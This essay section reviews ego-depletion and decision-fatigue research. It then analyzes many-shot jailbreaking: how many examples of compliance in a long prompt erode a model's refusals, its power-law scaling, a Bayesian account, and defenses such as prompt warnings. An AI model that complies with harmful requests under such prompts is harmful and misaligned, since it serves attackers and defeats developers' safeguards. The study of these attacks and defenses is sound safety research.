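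He blames the 2016 failure on haste, saying the organizers wanted a quick procedure that a computer could run anywhere and turned down the ones he suggested. He also says a later reanalysis found the predicted effect to the limited extent that the procedure had depleted people.

Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who once worked on depletion and became a critic of it, accepts the new result but not that conclusion. Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, argues that Dang's team produced ordinary mental fatigue, which psychologists have studied for more than a century. The original theory claimed something more surprising, that a few minutes of resisting a cookie could use up a special resource. In his view, the more than 1,000 studies of depletion mostly used short, weak tasks, and a success with a long task doesn't rescue them. Researchers would have to test each of those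 claims again, with about 320 people per experiment. (Inzlicht discloses that he has written a methods paper with Dang.)

They agree about more than the titles of their essays suggest. Both accept that long, demanding effort makes people worse at a later task that requires control, and both think brief laboratory tasks are a poor way to produce this effect. Baumeister writes that "ego depletion is a kind of fatigue." They still disagree about whether the older experiments found anything.

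Inzlicht has the stronger argument. If a few minutes of a task is too little to deplete anyone, that would explain the failed replications, but it would also make the early successes hard to believe. The radish eaters sat with the cookies for about five minutes, and the reported effect size was 1.79. A forty-minute task that people find exhausting produced an effect less than a fifth as large.

The multi-laboratory studies of depletion don't fit Baumeister's suggestion that replications do better with live interaction than with computers. In the Vohs study, experimenters met participants in person and gave them paper puzzles, and the effect was close to zero. Dang's 2025 study used computer tasks, partly online, and found the largest effect of the four.

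The claim that the failed replications never created a depleted state has another problem. Unless depletion can be measured without looking at the second task, no failure could ever count against the theory. Vohs and colleagues easily created depletion if it is measured by participants' ratings of effort, but barely did if it is measured by their ratings of tiredness. Effort should be the relevant measure under the 1998 model, which holds that exerting self-control runs down the supply whether or not people feel tired. A defender who chooses tiredness instead can explain the failure, but comes close to Inzlicht's position.

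An exploratory result in the Vohs study seems to support the choice of tiredness, because the depletion effect was larger among people who reported more fatigue. But the study didn't randomly assign people to feel tired, and those who find a task exhausting may differ in other ways from those who don't. Participants also rated their tiredness only after the second task, so doing badly on it could have affected their answers. The reanalysis that Baumeister cites has a similar problem if it selects people on whom the first task seemed to work.

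Some of Baumeister's descriptions of the evidence are too generous. He writes that one multi-laboratory replication "worked beautifully," apparently meaning Dang's 2021 study, which found an effect about a fifth the size of the original. He also says that an editor made another team, which must be Vohs's, put its significant result in a supplementary file. The detailed analysis is in that file, but the published abstract reports the result.

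Inzlicht slightly overstates the case when he says that the large replications found no effect at all, because their results allow for a small one. He also says that fatigue typically takes hours to appear, but the 2025 study found an effect after at most 40 minutes.

### Decision fatigue outside the laboratory

Both men also cite evidence from working life, where people exert themselves for much longer than in an experiment. Most of this evidence concerns decision fatigue, the idea that making many decisions wears people down and makes their later decisions worse.

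In the best-known study, published in 2011, Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that Israeli judges granted about 65% of parole requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after a food break. The researchers suggested that tired judges fall back on refusing parole, the easy option because it leaves things as they are.

The drop is far larger than anything in the depletion experiments, which is a reason to look for another cause. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of the cases wasn't random, and that prisoners without lawyers, who are less likely to get parole, tended to come last before a break. The magazine Success describes a later analysis showing that scheduling could produce the same pattern even with a perfectly rational judge. If cases that end in parole take longer, for example, a judge who avoids starting long cases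 just before lunch will mostly hear short ones then, and most of those will end in refusal. Fatigue may have contributed, but the study can't show how much.

Inzlicht and Baumeister both cite studies finding that medical workers clean their hands less often toward the end of a 12-hour shift and that physicians prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics late in the day. Baumeister describes the physicians as giving in to patients' demands, which would make this the closest parallel in the field research to a chatbot that stops refusing. But a higher prescribing rate late in the day doesn't show that patients asked for antibiotics and physicians gave in. The patients seen later may be different, or a physician who is running late may not have time to explain why an antibiotic won't help. A nurse near the end of a shift may likewise skip handwashing because the ward is busy.

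To separate fatigue from the time of day, researchers need to compare tired and fresh people doing the same work at the same hour. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) did this in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They used records of 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where 174 nurses rated how urgently each caller needed to be seen. In the early afternoon, nurses finishing the morning shift worked alongside nurses who had just arrived, and both groups took calls from the same pool in an essentially random order. On average, the morning nurses had been working for 6.5 hours and the afternoon nurses for about 35 minutes.

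Andersson and colleagues predicted that tired nurses would more often choose the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint, and would give higher ratings to be on the safe side. They developed the predictions on an earlier set of 203,100 cases and registered their plan before getting access to the new data. They also planned to compare calls just before and just after a break.

The results supported neither prediction. In the 9,648 calls from the overlapping shifts, the morning nurses rated urgency 0.05 standard deviations higher, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.10. Before a break, the differences were small and opposite to what both predictions implied.

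The paper's headline figure is that the data were at least 22 times more likely under no effect than under decision fatigue. This makes the evidence sound stronger than it is, because the calculation used a version of decision fatigue that allowed for enormous effects. A version that predicted only small effects would have fitted the urgency ratings from the overlapping shifts about as well as no effect did. The interval is a better guide, and it suggests that six hours of work could have raised the ratings slightly but that a large increase is unlikely.

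In the same records, tired and fresh nurses who took calls at the same time gave the highest rating to nearly the same share of calls. Across all calls, the share rose over the day, from 14.8% at around eight in the morning to 19.3% at around six in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. A researcher who looked only at the time of day could easily have mistaken this rise for decision fatigue, but people call about different problems at night, when ordinary clinics are closed.

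One of the researchers, Emil Persson, had worked on an earlier study that did seem to find decision fatigue. Linköping University (2019) reported that orthopedic surgeons were less likely to schedule an operation for patients they saw late in a shift. The share of patients scheduled for surgery fell from about 40% for the first patient to 20% for the last. A surgeon's appointments follow a schedule, so the last patients may differ from the first. The advice line avoids this problem because its calls come in random order.

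Nobody asked the nurses in the Swedish study how tired they were, and they had software to guide them through each call, which may have protected their judgment. Rating urgency also differs from resisting an impulse, so the study is a better test of decision fatigue than of ego depletion.

*Thinking versus Doing* (Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues, 2026) found that, among similar patients, emergency physicians admitted 28% more to the hospital when their cognitive load was in its highest tenth than when it was in its lowest. But a physician with too much to think about may admit a patient as a sensible precaution, because there isn't time to be sure the person can safely go home. That needn't involve any loss of self-control.

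## Competing explanations of the decline after effort

Long, demanding work probably makes people somewhat worse at a later task that requires control, even if a few minutes of restraint has little effect. Psychologists disagree about why, and the cause affects the remedy. If the pharmacist who released the drug at the end of her shift had run low on some mental resource, she needed a break, but a reminder of why the rule exists might have been enough if she had stopped caring about it.

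### What gets worse

The number of errors can't show whether people have become less able to hold back or just less careful. *Strong Effort Manipulations Reduce Response Caution* separates the two in four preregistered studies with 686 people. Each person did a Stroop task after a demanding task and after an easy one, so the comparison didn't depend on two groups being alike.

The researchers analyzed the answers with a drift-diffusion model, which treats a quick decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The person answers when the total reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer. The drift rate is how fast the evidence builds up on average. The distance between the boundaries is how much evidence the person requires, which psychologists call response caution. For someone who starts halfway between the boundaries,

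error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(a × v))

where a is the distance between the boundaries, v is the drift rate, and the noise is set to 1. Suppose v is 2. Reducing a from 1.5 to 1.2 raises the error rate from 4.7% to 8.3% and makes the average decision about 90 milliseconds faster. The person takes in information as quickly as before but settles for less of it.

The demanding task lowered the boundary but did not change the drift rate. It also had no effect on inhibition, either in the usual Stroop scores or in a version of the model built for conflicting cues. So people could apparently still do the next task, but they took less care over it. Lower caution might also explain some of the errors in the 2025 replication, since a hasty press in a go/no-go task looks like a failure of inhibition.

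This is good evidence about what declines, at least in tasks that take a second or so per answer. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because someone saving energy and someone who has lost interest would both settle for less evidence before answering.

### Conservation

If the first task used up the supply of willpower, no reward should improve performance on the second. Muraven and Slessareva tested this with 43 students in *Mechanisms of Self-Control Failure* (2003). For five minutes, some students wrote down their thoughts while trying not to think of a white bear, and the others memorized words. Before they all worked on impossible tracing puzzles, the experimenter told some of them that the study might help develop treatments for Alzheimer's disease.

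Students who had suppressed thoughts of the bear persisted for 31.2 minutes if they had heard about Alzheimer's and 20.5 minutes if they hadn't. Among those who had heard about it, the bear group did no worse than the memory group, which persisted for 27.1 minutes. (The paper prints these times as seconds, but several students reached a 45-minute limit, so the unit must be minutes.) A second experiment found a similar improvement when students believed their effort would benefit themselves.

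Muraven and Slessareva argue that the two initial tasks differed only in how much self-control they required, because students rated them about equally difficult and frustrating. Their sample of 43 people is too small to support that conclusion. They put their chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.4 at roughly 70%, but it is nearer 25%.

As Vohs, Baumeister and Schmeichel (2012) note, some researchers took the incentive result to mean that depleted people lack motivation, not energy. Defenders of the resource model replied that depleted people still have some energy left but become more reluctant to use it before it runs out. In this view, they will use more of it if they have a good enough reason.

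A distinct prediction of the conservation explanation is that depleted people should hold back most when they expect another demand. In *Conserving Self-Control Strength* (2006), Muraven, Shmueli and Burkley had 93 students either suppress thoughts of a white bear or do multiplication problems. The students then learned that they would hold one hand in ice water for as long as they could, and afterwards watch a very funny comedian. Half were told they would have to keep a straight face.

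Students who had suppressed thoughts and expected to suppress laughter took their hands out of the water soonest and rated saving their strength as more important than the others did. Expecting to suppress laughter made no significant difference on average, so an unpleasant prospect alone doesn't seem to explain the result. In the paper's later experiments, people who had held back did better on the task they were saving themselves for. This is the most useful evidence for conservation, because people who had lost interest would have no reason to do better later.

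But these experiments were small and date from a period when small studies nearly always found depletion, and the key result in the ice-water study only just reached significance. Conservation also makes the resource model harder to test, because the model can fit both poor performance, if people were saving their supply, and good performance, if they were drawing on it.

One way to test the idea that willpower draws on a reserve is to look for the point where the reserve runs out. Vohs, Baumeister and Schmeichel reported that incentives helped people who were mildly depleted but not those who had exerted much more self-control beforehand. A large preregistered study of this difference would be more useful than another demonstration that incentives help. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review that defends the theory, now emphasizes conservation over exhaustion and says the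 alternative explanations have largely failed. Several of those explanations have serious problems, but so does the evidence that willpower depends on a limited supply.

### Shifts in motivation and attention

Inzlicht and Schmeichel (2012), in *What is ego depletion?*, proposed an explanation that doesn't depend on a limited supply of willpower. After exerting self-control, people become less motivated to restrain themselves and more motivated to do something they enjoy. Their attention also shifts from signs that they need to be careful to possible rewards. The pharmacist would focus less on the blank line on the form and more on the prospect of ending the argument.

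This easily explains the effect of incentives, since an incentive is a reason to care. It also fits a finding cited in *attentional and motivational mechanisms of self control*, that people keep up their self-control on a second task if they did the first more out of choice. *A temporary deficiency in self‐control* reports that, after earlier effort, people's motivation predicted how many errors they made on an antisaccade task, but only among people the researchers had not prompted to think about themselves. Motivation wasn't randomly assigned, though, and people may enjoy a task more because they are good at it.

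Two studies count against explaining depletion as a plain loss of motivation, which should make depleted people say that they care less about the second task. In an experiment with 100 people in *The Benefits of Self-Set Goals*, those who had done the depleting task set themselves stronger goals for the next part of a Stroop task than the others did (1.41 compared with 0.92 on the rating scale). The paper's first experiment had the same result. In the 36-laboratory study, people in the depletion group were just as motivated to do well as the others. People can sincerely intend to do well and then not try very hard, but a theory based on motivation has to distinguish intention from effort and measure the right one.

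Mlynski, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Control Following Prior Exertion*, measured effort by the rise in systolic blood pressure while people worked. They compared the motivation shift with compensatory effort. If motivation shifts, depleted people should put in less effort unless something is at stake. The compensatory account predicts that they should put in extra effort to perform as well as before, provided the reward is worth it. Either way, the effect of an incentive should depend on whether people are depleted.

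In a preregistered experiment with 172 people, effort depended only on the incentive, and performance was the same in all four conditions. The first task had clearly been demanding, judging by blood pressure and people's own reports. But since performance never fell, there was no decline to explain, so the experiment is stronger evidence against ego depletion itself than against a motivational explanation of a decline that does occur. With about 43 people per condition, it could have missed a modest effect.

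### Opportunity cost

To explain why mental work feels effortful, Robert Kurzban and colleagues (2013) proposed that the feeling tracks the value of whatever else a person could be doing. A mind can do only a few things at once, so working on one task means giving up others. In a passage quoted in *When do we experience effort?* (2026), they call the feeling of effort "the conscious, experienced measurement of the costs" of carrying on.

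*Feeling the force* explains that the alternative to a task can be as simple as daydreaming, which is always available and immediately rewarding. An easy memory task leaves some room for daydreaming and a hard one leaves hardly any, so the hard task means giving up more of it and feels worse.

Time matters because the reward for a task is often fixed. A student who gets 10 euros for an experiment, however long it takes, has earned a euro a minute after 10 minutes but only 20 cents a minute after 50. The task becomes less attractive compared with daydreaming, so the student eases off. Raising the pay should bring the effort back.

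In *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions*, Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022) object that a brain with a good reason to switch tasks could just switch, without first producing a feeling of fatigue. This isn't very persuasive, because the same could be said of pain, which is useful because it feels bad. They also point to burnout and depression, in which fatigue keeps people from enjoying the alternatives it is supposed to steer them toward. This objection is stronger, but a useful signal can still go wrong in illness, as happens in chronic pain.

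The opportunity cost theory explains results from the two-task design less well. It explains why people tire of a task as they continue it, but when the second task starts, the reward is new and both groups have the same alternatives. Something from the first task must carry over to make the second feel more effortful, and explaining what carries over requires a further assumption.

### Beliefs about willpower

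Some people think that resisting temptation drains them, while others find that it gives them energy. Veronika Job, Carol Dweck and Gregory Walton (2010) proposed that only people who believe willpower is limited show depletion. In their explanation, someone who holds this belief takes a hard task as a reason to slack off afterwards. Bermúdez and Murray (2024), in *Believe in your self-control*, contrast this with digestion, which presumably worked the same way in the 18th century whatever people thought about it. Beliefs about self-control could change self-control itself because they affect how hard people try.

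In the original study, 60 people filled in a questionnaire about willpower, did an easy or hard letter-crossing task, and then did a Stroop task. The hard version led to more errors on the Stroop task only among people who believed willpower is limited. In another experiment, changing people's beliefs about willpower changed this effect.

Carruth, Ramos and Miyake (2023), in *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?*, found problems with the 60-person study. The analysis seems to have treated 1,440 answers, 24 from each person, as if each came from a different person, which makes chance differences much more likely to look like real effects. The depletion group had also worked from a blurred page and the control group from a clear one.

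In a preregistered replication with 187 people, Carruth and colleagues gave everyone clear text. The hard task didn't increase errors on average, and belief in limited willpower didn't make people more vulnerable to its effects. One of four statistical tests found a link with belief, but it ran in the opposite direction, and with four tests, one such result could easily be due to chance.

Other studies have given the theory little more support. In *On the robustness and replicability of the moderating influence of willpower mindset*, Miyake and Carruth (2023) found 13 published studies that tested whether people's existing beliefs about willpower affected depletion. Only one clearly supported the theory. Two found more depletion among people who thought willpower was unlimited, and eight found no significant difference. Those eight had a median of about 276 participants, compared with 126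 in the five that reported some influence of belief.

None of the studies that asked about people's beliefs about willpower after the depleting task found that those beliefs had an influence. Asking at the start may therefore suggest to people how they ought to behave. Bermúdez and Murray list research linking belief in unlimited willpower to better study habits and more support for partners, but coping well may instead lead people to believe their willpower is unlimited. For now, beliefs are a poor explanation of the decline, even if they matter in other ways.

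### Changes in the brain

Wiehler and colleagues looked for a physical cause. For more than six hours, 24 people did difficult versions of letter tasks and 16 did easy versions. In one task, they had to say whether each letter matched the one shown three letters earlier, or one letter earlier in the easy version.

Between blocks, participants made choices about money, such as a smaller sum soon or 50 euros later, or a smaller sum for little effort or 50 euros for more. The researchers tailored the options so that each person chose the smaller sum about half the time at the start of the day. By the evening, the group with the hard tasks chose it more often, while the other group hardly changed. Choices about lotteries, which require neither waiting nor effort, didn't shift.

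Yet the hard-task group's accuracy on the letter tasks didn't decline faster than the easy group's, and both groups reported the same increase in tiredness. Wiehler and colleagues suggest that people kept up their performance because correct answers earned money. If so, fatigue appeared only where the payoff for thinking carefully was less clear.

Brain scans during the day measured glutamate, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal each other and that can damage them if too much collects outside the cells. By the last session, the hard-task group had more glutamate than the easy-task group in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in control. The groups did not differ in this way in the visual cortex. Wiehler and colleagues proposed that hard thinking makes glutamate build up, and that the brain prevents harm by making further control more effortful.

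The gap arose mainly because glutamate fell in the easy group, whereas the researchers had expected it to rise in the hard group. A second measurement, of how freely glutamate and a related chemical moved, did rise in the hard group, and the researchers took this as a sign of build-up outside the cells.

Möller (2022), in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, checked whether the reported amounts of glutamate were plausible. The groups differed by about 10%, or roughly 1 millimole per liter. The space outside cells makes up about a fifth of the cortex, so if all the extra glutamate were there, its concentration in that space would have to rise by 5 millimoles per liter. The normal concentration there is about 0.003 millimoles per liter, and a few hundredths of a millimole per liter kills cells within minutes.

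So the scanner can't have been measuring mainly glutamate that had collected outside cells. Möller suggests that the result could reflect changes in how cells process energy, or that the easy group's task became routine and needed less activity. Hard work might also use up some other substance, an idea close to the original resource model. The finding that people's choices shifted doesn't depend on the glutamate explanation. Later papers such as *Operational drift* (2026) still cite glutamate build-up as an established cause of fatigue.

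Another possibility is that overused parts of the brain start to fall asleep. In *Prolonged exertion of self-control causes increased sleep-like frontal brain activity*, Ordali, Marcos-Prieto and colleagues (2024) had people spend about 45 minutes on tasks that did or didn't require self-control. In a first study of 44 people, scalp electrodes recorded a larger increase in slow waves, like those of deep sleep, over the front of the brain in the self-control group than in the other group.

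Everyone then played games for money. In one, each player chose between sharing peacefully and trying to seize the whole prize. In the self-control group, 41% chose peace, compared with 86% of the others. A second study, with 403 people and no brain recordings, also found more aggressive choices and more random punishment of other players.

The result for aggression is fairly solid, since it appeared in both samples, but there was no effect on sharing or generosity in other games. Performance on a go/no-go task didn't change either, although the larger study should have had a good chance of detecting an effect like the one in Dang's 2025 replication. Ordali and colleagues suggest that practice may have offset fatigue. They had no comparison group doing equally hard work that required a different ability, so the slow waves may result from demanding work in general.

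The decline after effort may not be specific to self-control. *Neural fatigue by passive induction*, a preregistered study, found that repeated exposure to stimuli could tire the brain networks that process those stimuli, even when people made no effort. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* combines several explanations, proposing that the brain's control circuits weaken with use and that people also weigh energy and missed opportunities. Such a combination is plausible, but a theory with so many causes can fit almost any result.

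### Incentives, rest and if-then plans

An incentive can improve a tired person's performance, but the fatigue may remain. Muraven and Slessareva recall that tired radar operators in the Second World War missed enemy targets even though lives depended on their attention. A hospital that relied on reminding its pharmacists how much safety matters would risk similar lapses at the end of long shifts.

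Rest is the obvious remedy, but it isn't clear how much people need. In the early two-task experiments, ten minutes seemed to be enough. People may need longer breaks after longer work. *Effort-based decision-making and cognitive fatigue* describes a study in which people still seemed mentally tired 20 minutes after a 32-minute task. *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery* (2026) reports that brain activity took several minutes to return to its earlier pattern after a memory task, and longer after a harder version. If slow waves or leftover chemicals cause the decline, people may not fully recover until they sleep.

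Research on walks in nature and similar breaks provides limited evidence about recovery from fatigue. *Operational drift* reports that only 29% of the studies in one meta-analysis deliberately tired people first. In the main analysis of *Differential effects of caffeine, acute aerobic exercise, and placebo on mental fatigue* (2026), neither caffeine nor exercise reduced the fatigue people felt after a 30-minute Stroop task more than a placebo did.

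An if-then plan reduces the effort of self-control by settling the decision in advance. The pharmacist might decide before her shift, "If anyone asks me to skip the second signature, I will call the duty manager." When the doctor asks, she only has to recognize the situation and make the call, without weighing his arguments again.

Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2003) tested if-then plans on the Stroop task. Depleted people who had planned to ignore each word's meaning and name its color did as well as people who weren't depleted. In 2006 Peter Gollwitzer and Sheeran averaged 94 tests of if-then plans, mostly with people who weren't depleted, and found an effect size (d) of 0.65 on reaching goals. The true benefit is probably smaller, because a similar average for ego depletion was followed by much lower estimates. Still, making a plan takes almost no effort, and it could help whether tired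 people are short of energy, interest or attention.

The explanations are hard to tell apart because all of them allow incentives to help at least some of the time. They differ more on the effects of rest and on whether the decline spreads to unrelated tasks. *Self-regulation and depletion of limited resources*, an early review, concluded that only tasks requiring self-control suffer. Theorists haven't spelled out every prediction, so some entries in the table are inferences from the proposed mechanism.

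| Explanation | Incentives | Rest | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Help until the reserve runs low, then leave less for later | Restores the supply | Decline if they require self-control, but not if they are merely difficult |
| Shift of motivation and attention | Help by giving people a reason to care | Helps if it restores interest; an enjoyable activity may do as well | Decline if they feel like a duty, but not if people enjoy them |
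| Opportunity cost | Help whenever they outweigh the alternatives | Unnecessary if the next task is rewarding enough | Decline only if they pay poorly compared with the alternatives |
| Beliefs about willpower | Help people who believe in a limited supply; others need no help | Needed only by people who believe they need it | Decline if people think the first task has drained them |
| Changes in the brain | Help for a while, but don't remove the fatigue | Needed, perhaps including sleep | Decline if they rely on the same tired brain regions |

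## Many examples of compliance: many-shot jailbreaking

Every explanation of the decline in self-control after effort starts with a person who has already done something demanding. In many-shot jailbreaking, the model has done no earlier work, and many examples in the prompt of an assistant complying with harmful requests can be enough to weaken its refusals.

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this effect. Earlier researchers had tried only a handful of examples, partly because models could not take in many more. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a model at the start of 2023 could typically process about 4,000 tokens at once, roughly a long essay. Just over a year later, some models could process a million or more, enough for several long novels.

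### What the 2024 study measured

Anil and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude 2.0 and also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Some tests used harmful requests, such as ones about weapons or disinformation. Others used yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, or harmless questions that the assistant in the examples answered with insults.

Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently, though not every time. On requests involving deception, a prompt with 205 examples produced harmful answers 61% of the time. The rate for harmful requests was still rising in the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models adopt the harmful answers.

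The content of the examples mattered as well as their number. Examples that all concerned discrimination did not make Claude 2.0 comply with requests involving deception, but examples from a wide range of topics other than deception worked about as well as examples of deception itself. The model seems to have picked up a general pattern of compliance. Length alone can't explain the difference, and the model couldn't simply have copied the examples, because none in the mixed set showed how to answer a request involving deception.

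Anil and colleagues also gave models growing numbers of examples of harmless tasks, such as trivia and common-sense reasoning, and the models improved along the same kind of curve. This is the main reason to think that many-shot jailbreaking is a form of in-context learning. It is also a reason to doubt that the long prompt tires the model in any ordinary sense, because we would expect a tired person to get worse at trivia too.

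### The power law

Counting harmful answers can miss large changes in their probability when they are rare. If extra examples raise the chance of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a researcher who collects a few hundred answers will probably see none in either case. Anil and colleagues therefore also recorded the probability (p) that a model assigned to a given harmful answer, and took its negative logarithm, −ln p. This is 0 when the answer is certain, 0.7 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 1%, so lower values mean the harmful answer is more likely.

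On average, the results followed a power law:

−ln p = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, C sets the height of the curve, and α, which the researchers call the slope, sets how quickly it falls. K is the value the curve approaches as n grows. When K is zero, the curve is a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes, so researchers can use short prompts to forecast the effect of longer ones.

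Suppose that C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0. (These values are invented.)

| Examples (n) | −ln p | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 2% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

Each time the number of examples quadruples, −ln p halves, where p is the probability of the harmful answer. Going from one example to four makes that answer more than fifty times as likely, but it is still so rare that someone counting answers could easily miss the change. The model's probability of complying may therefore have been rising from the first example, and the finding that five examples had no effect doesn't show that there was a threshold.

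Converting to a percentage is simplest for one-word answers, such as those to the personality questions. For a long answer, p is the probability of one exact wording, which is tiny even if the model is sure to comply using different wording, so the share of harmful answers is still a useful measure.

The shared curve is only moderate evidence that harmful and harmless examples work by the same mechanism, because many unrelated processes follow power laws. Anil and colleagues also showed that a simplified mathematical model of attention can produce such curves, but they did not test whether this is what happens in real language models.

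### Examples as evidence

The power law describes how the effect grows but doesn't explain why it occurs. One explanation uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence. During pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of speakers. Under the Bayesian account, its output depends on how probable each kind of speaker is, given the text so far. Safety training greatly raises the initial probability of an assistant that refuses harmful requests. Each example of compliance is then evidence for an assistant that complies.

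Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favor of the refusing assistant, and each example is 1.1 times as likely to come from the complying one. This figure of 1.1 is the likelihood ratio. After n examples,

odds of the complying assistant = 1.1^n / 1,000

The odds are even after about 73 examples, when 1.1^n reaches 1,000 (ln 1,000 / ln 1.1 ≈ 72.5). The probability of the complying assistant is only 0.16% after five examples, about 11% after 50, and 93% after 100. Each example adds the same amount of evidence, but the probability hardly changes at first and then rises steeply.

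A ratio of 1.1 is surprisingly low. An assistant that refuses harmful requests would almost never write any of the example answers, so a single example should be nearly conclusive evidence that the assistant complies. Perhaps text in a prompt is weak evidence of how the model should reply, because a user can put anything there.

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) turned this account into a formula that can be fitted to data. It has separate terms for the starting probability of each behavior, how strongly each example counts, and how likely the next answer is under each behavior. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning lowered the starting probability of harmful behavior, but the model could still learn that behavior from examples, and enough examples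 overcame the lower starting probability.

The worked example shows why a lower starting probability gives limited protection. If safety training changed the odds against a harmful answer from 1,000 to 1 to a million to 1, such an answer would become about a thousand times rarer for a prompt without examples. But the odds would still become even after about 145 examples, only twice as many as before. Anil and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Wolf and others (2023) that if a model updates in a Bayesian way, a long enough prompt can elicit any behavior the model is capable of.

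Arora and colleagues found signs that heavier training can change more than a model's starting probabilities. In small models trained on artificial sequences, a little further training mostly changed those probabilities, but more of it also changed what the models had learned about the unwanted patterns. Larger models needed more training before the patterns stopped coming back. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning may have such a limited effect in real models because developers spend far less computing power on it than on pretraining.

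#### Evidence from steering

Other formulas fit the data about as well as Arora and colleagues' Bayesian formula. Across seven models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights, its average error was 0.163, compared with 0.160 to 0.168 for three alternatives that make no Bayesian assumptions. The Bayesian formula was better at forecasting in the small artificial models. When the researchers fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve, the Bayesian formula predicted the rest with an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law. Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with Bayesian updating but do not prove it.

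A more direct test changes the starting odds without changing the examples. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) did this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal state, which pushed the model toward or away from a personality such as a narcissist's. They then gave the model up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fitted the personality.

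If examples supply evidence and the push changes the starting odds, their effects on the log odds should add up. Bigelow and colleagues found that they did, over a moderate range of pushes. The model needed fewer examples to adopt the personality when pushed toward it, and more when pushed away. Their formula's predictions of how many examples this would take correlated at 0.97 with the observed numbers.

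This is better evidence than a well-fitting curve, because the researchers intervened on one part of the proposed mechanism and got the expected result. But the prediction was fairly easy, because they tested the formula on new strengths of push with the same model and personalities they had used to fit it.

Bigelow and colleagues also found that each additional example had less effect than the one before, so a constant ratio of 1.1 is a simplification. It would make compliance practically certain by 205 examples, but with that many examples Claude 2.0 complied with 61% of the deception requests. If the logarithm of the odds grew in proportion to n^0.8 instead of n, the odds in the worked example would reach 1 to 1 after about 212 examples, not 73.

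The main experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion weights and behaviors with only two alternatives. The formula describes averages over many questions better than individual answers. In some models, including Phi-4-mini, the pushes had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues call the probability of each personality a "belief," but they infer it from the model's outputs. Their results don't show that a model considers who is speaking the way a person might.

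*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) found that many-shot prompts can weaken refusals even when the examples are harmless. This is also hard to explain on this account, because harmless examples aren't evidence of an assistant that complies with harmful requests. The length of the prompt may have some effect of its own.

### What safety training changed

Safety training could weaken many-shot jailbreaking in two ways. It could raise the power-law curve, so that harmful answers start out less likely, or flatten it, so that each example has less effect. Anil and colleagues found that safety training raised the curve but didn't flatten it, whether the model learned to imitate good answers (supervised training) or was rewarded for the better answers it produced (reinforcement learning).

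In the invented example, it takes 64 examples to reach a 37% chance of a harmful answer. Doubling C to 16 raises the number to 256. Halving α to 0.25, with C still at 8, raises it to 4,096. A flatter curve therefore gives much more protection in long prompts, and a slope of zero would mean that examples had no effect.

The researchers then trained models to give harmless answers to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples, and tested them on prompts with up to about 30. The curve rose again, but its slope hardly changed. Anthropic wrote that this kind of training "merely delayed the jailbreak."

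Delay may be enough if the model's maximum context is short. But Anil and colleagues found that combining many-shot prompts with one other kind of jailbreak made harmful answers more likely at every length they tested, which would cancel part of the benefit. A second combination had mixed effects, depending on the number of examples. The researchers tested only a few training methods, on prompts far shorter than the ones that worked best against Claude 2.0. They don't rule out that another kind of training could flatten the curve.

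#### Why larger models were more susceptible

Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to have steeper curves and to need fewer examples before they complied. In the invented example, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise the chance of a harmful answer after 64 examples from 37% to 52%.

The likely reason is that larger models are often better at in-context learning. A model that needs fewer examples to learn a new classification task will also need fewer to learn a pattern of compliance. This makes the problem hard to fix, because making the model less responsive to examples would also make it less useful.

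The comparison varied size within one model family, so it is good evidence about the effect of size among models with similar training. It can't show whether a larger model from 2026 is more susceptible than a smaller one from 2023, because their safety training also differs.

### Defenses

Limiting the length of prompts would prevent the effect, but users would lose the benefits of long inputs. Anil and colleagues had more success changing the prompt before it reached the model. They tested two changes on the deception requests, with 205 examples in each prompt. The rate of harmful answers fell from 61% to 54% when they put examples of refusals before the prompt, and from 61% to 2% when they added written warnings before and after it.

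The refusal examples cut the odds of a harmful answer by a factor of about 1.3, and the warnings cut them by a factor of about 77. The weak effect of the refusals fits the Bayesian account, because a few refusals can't outweigh 205 examples of compliance if all examples count about equally. The strong effect of the warnings is harder to explain by counting examples. A warning may turn the examples into evidence of an attempted attack rather than evidence of how this assistant behaves. Anil and colleagues didn't measure whether the warnings also made the model refuse legitimate requests, which matters for using them in a product.

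Refusal examples may work better in other circumstances. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025), four of them brought the average success rate of other types of jailbreak below 10% on three open models. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes adding a single refusal at the end of a many-shot prompt, after all the examples of compliance. The overhead is the same regardless of the prompt's length, but the prompts in that study averaged between about 1,600 and 5,300 tokens, far shorter than the longest ones in the 2024 study.

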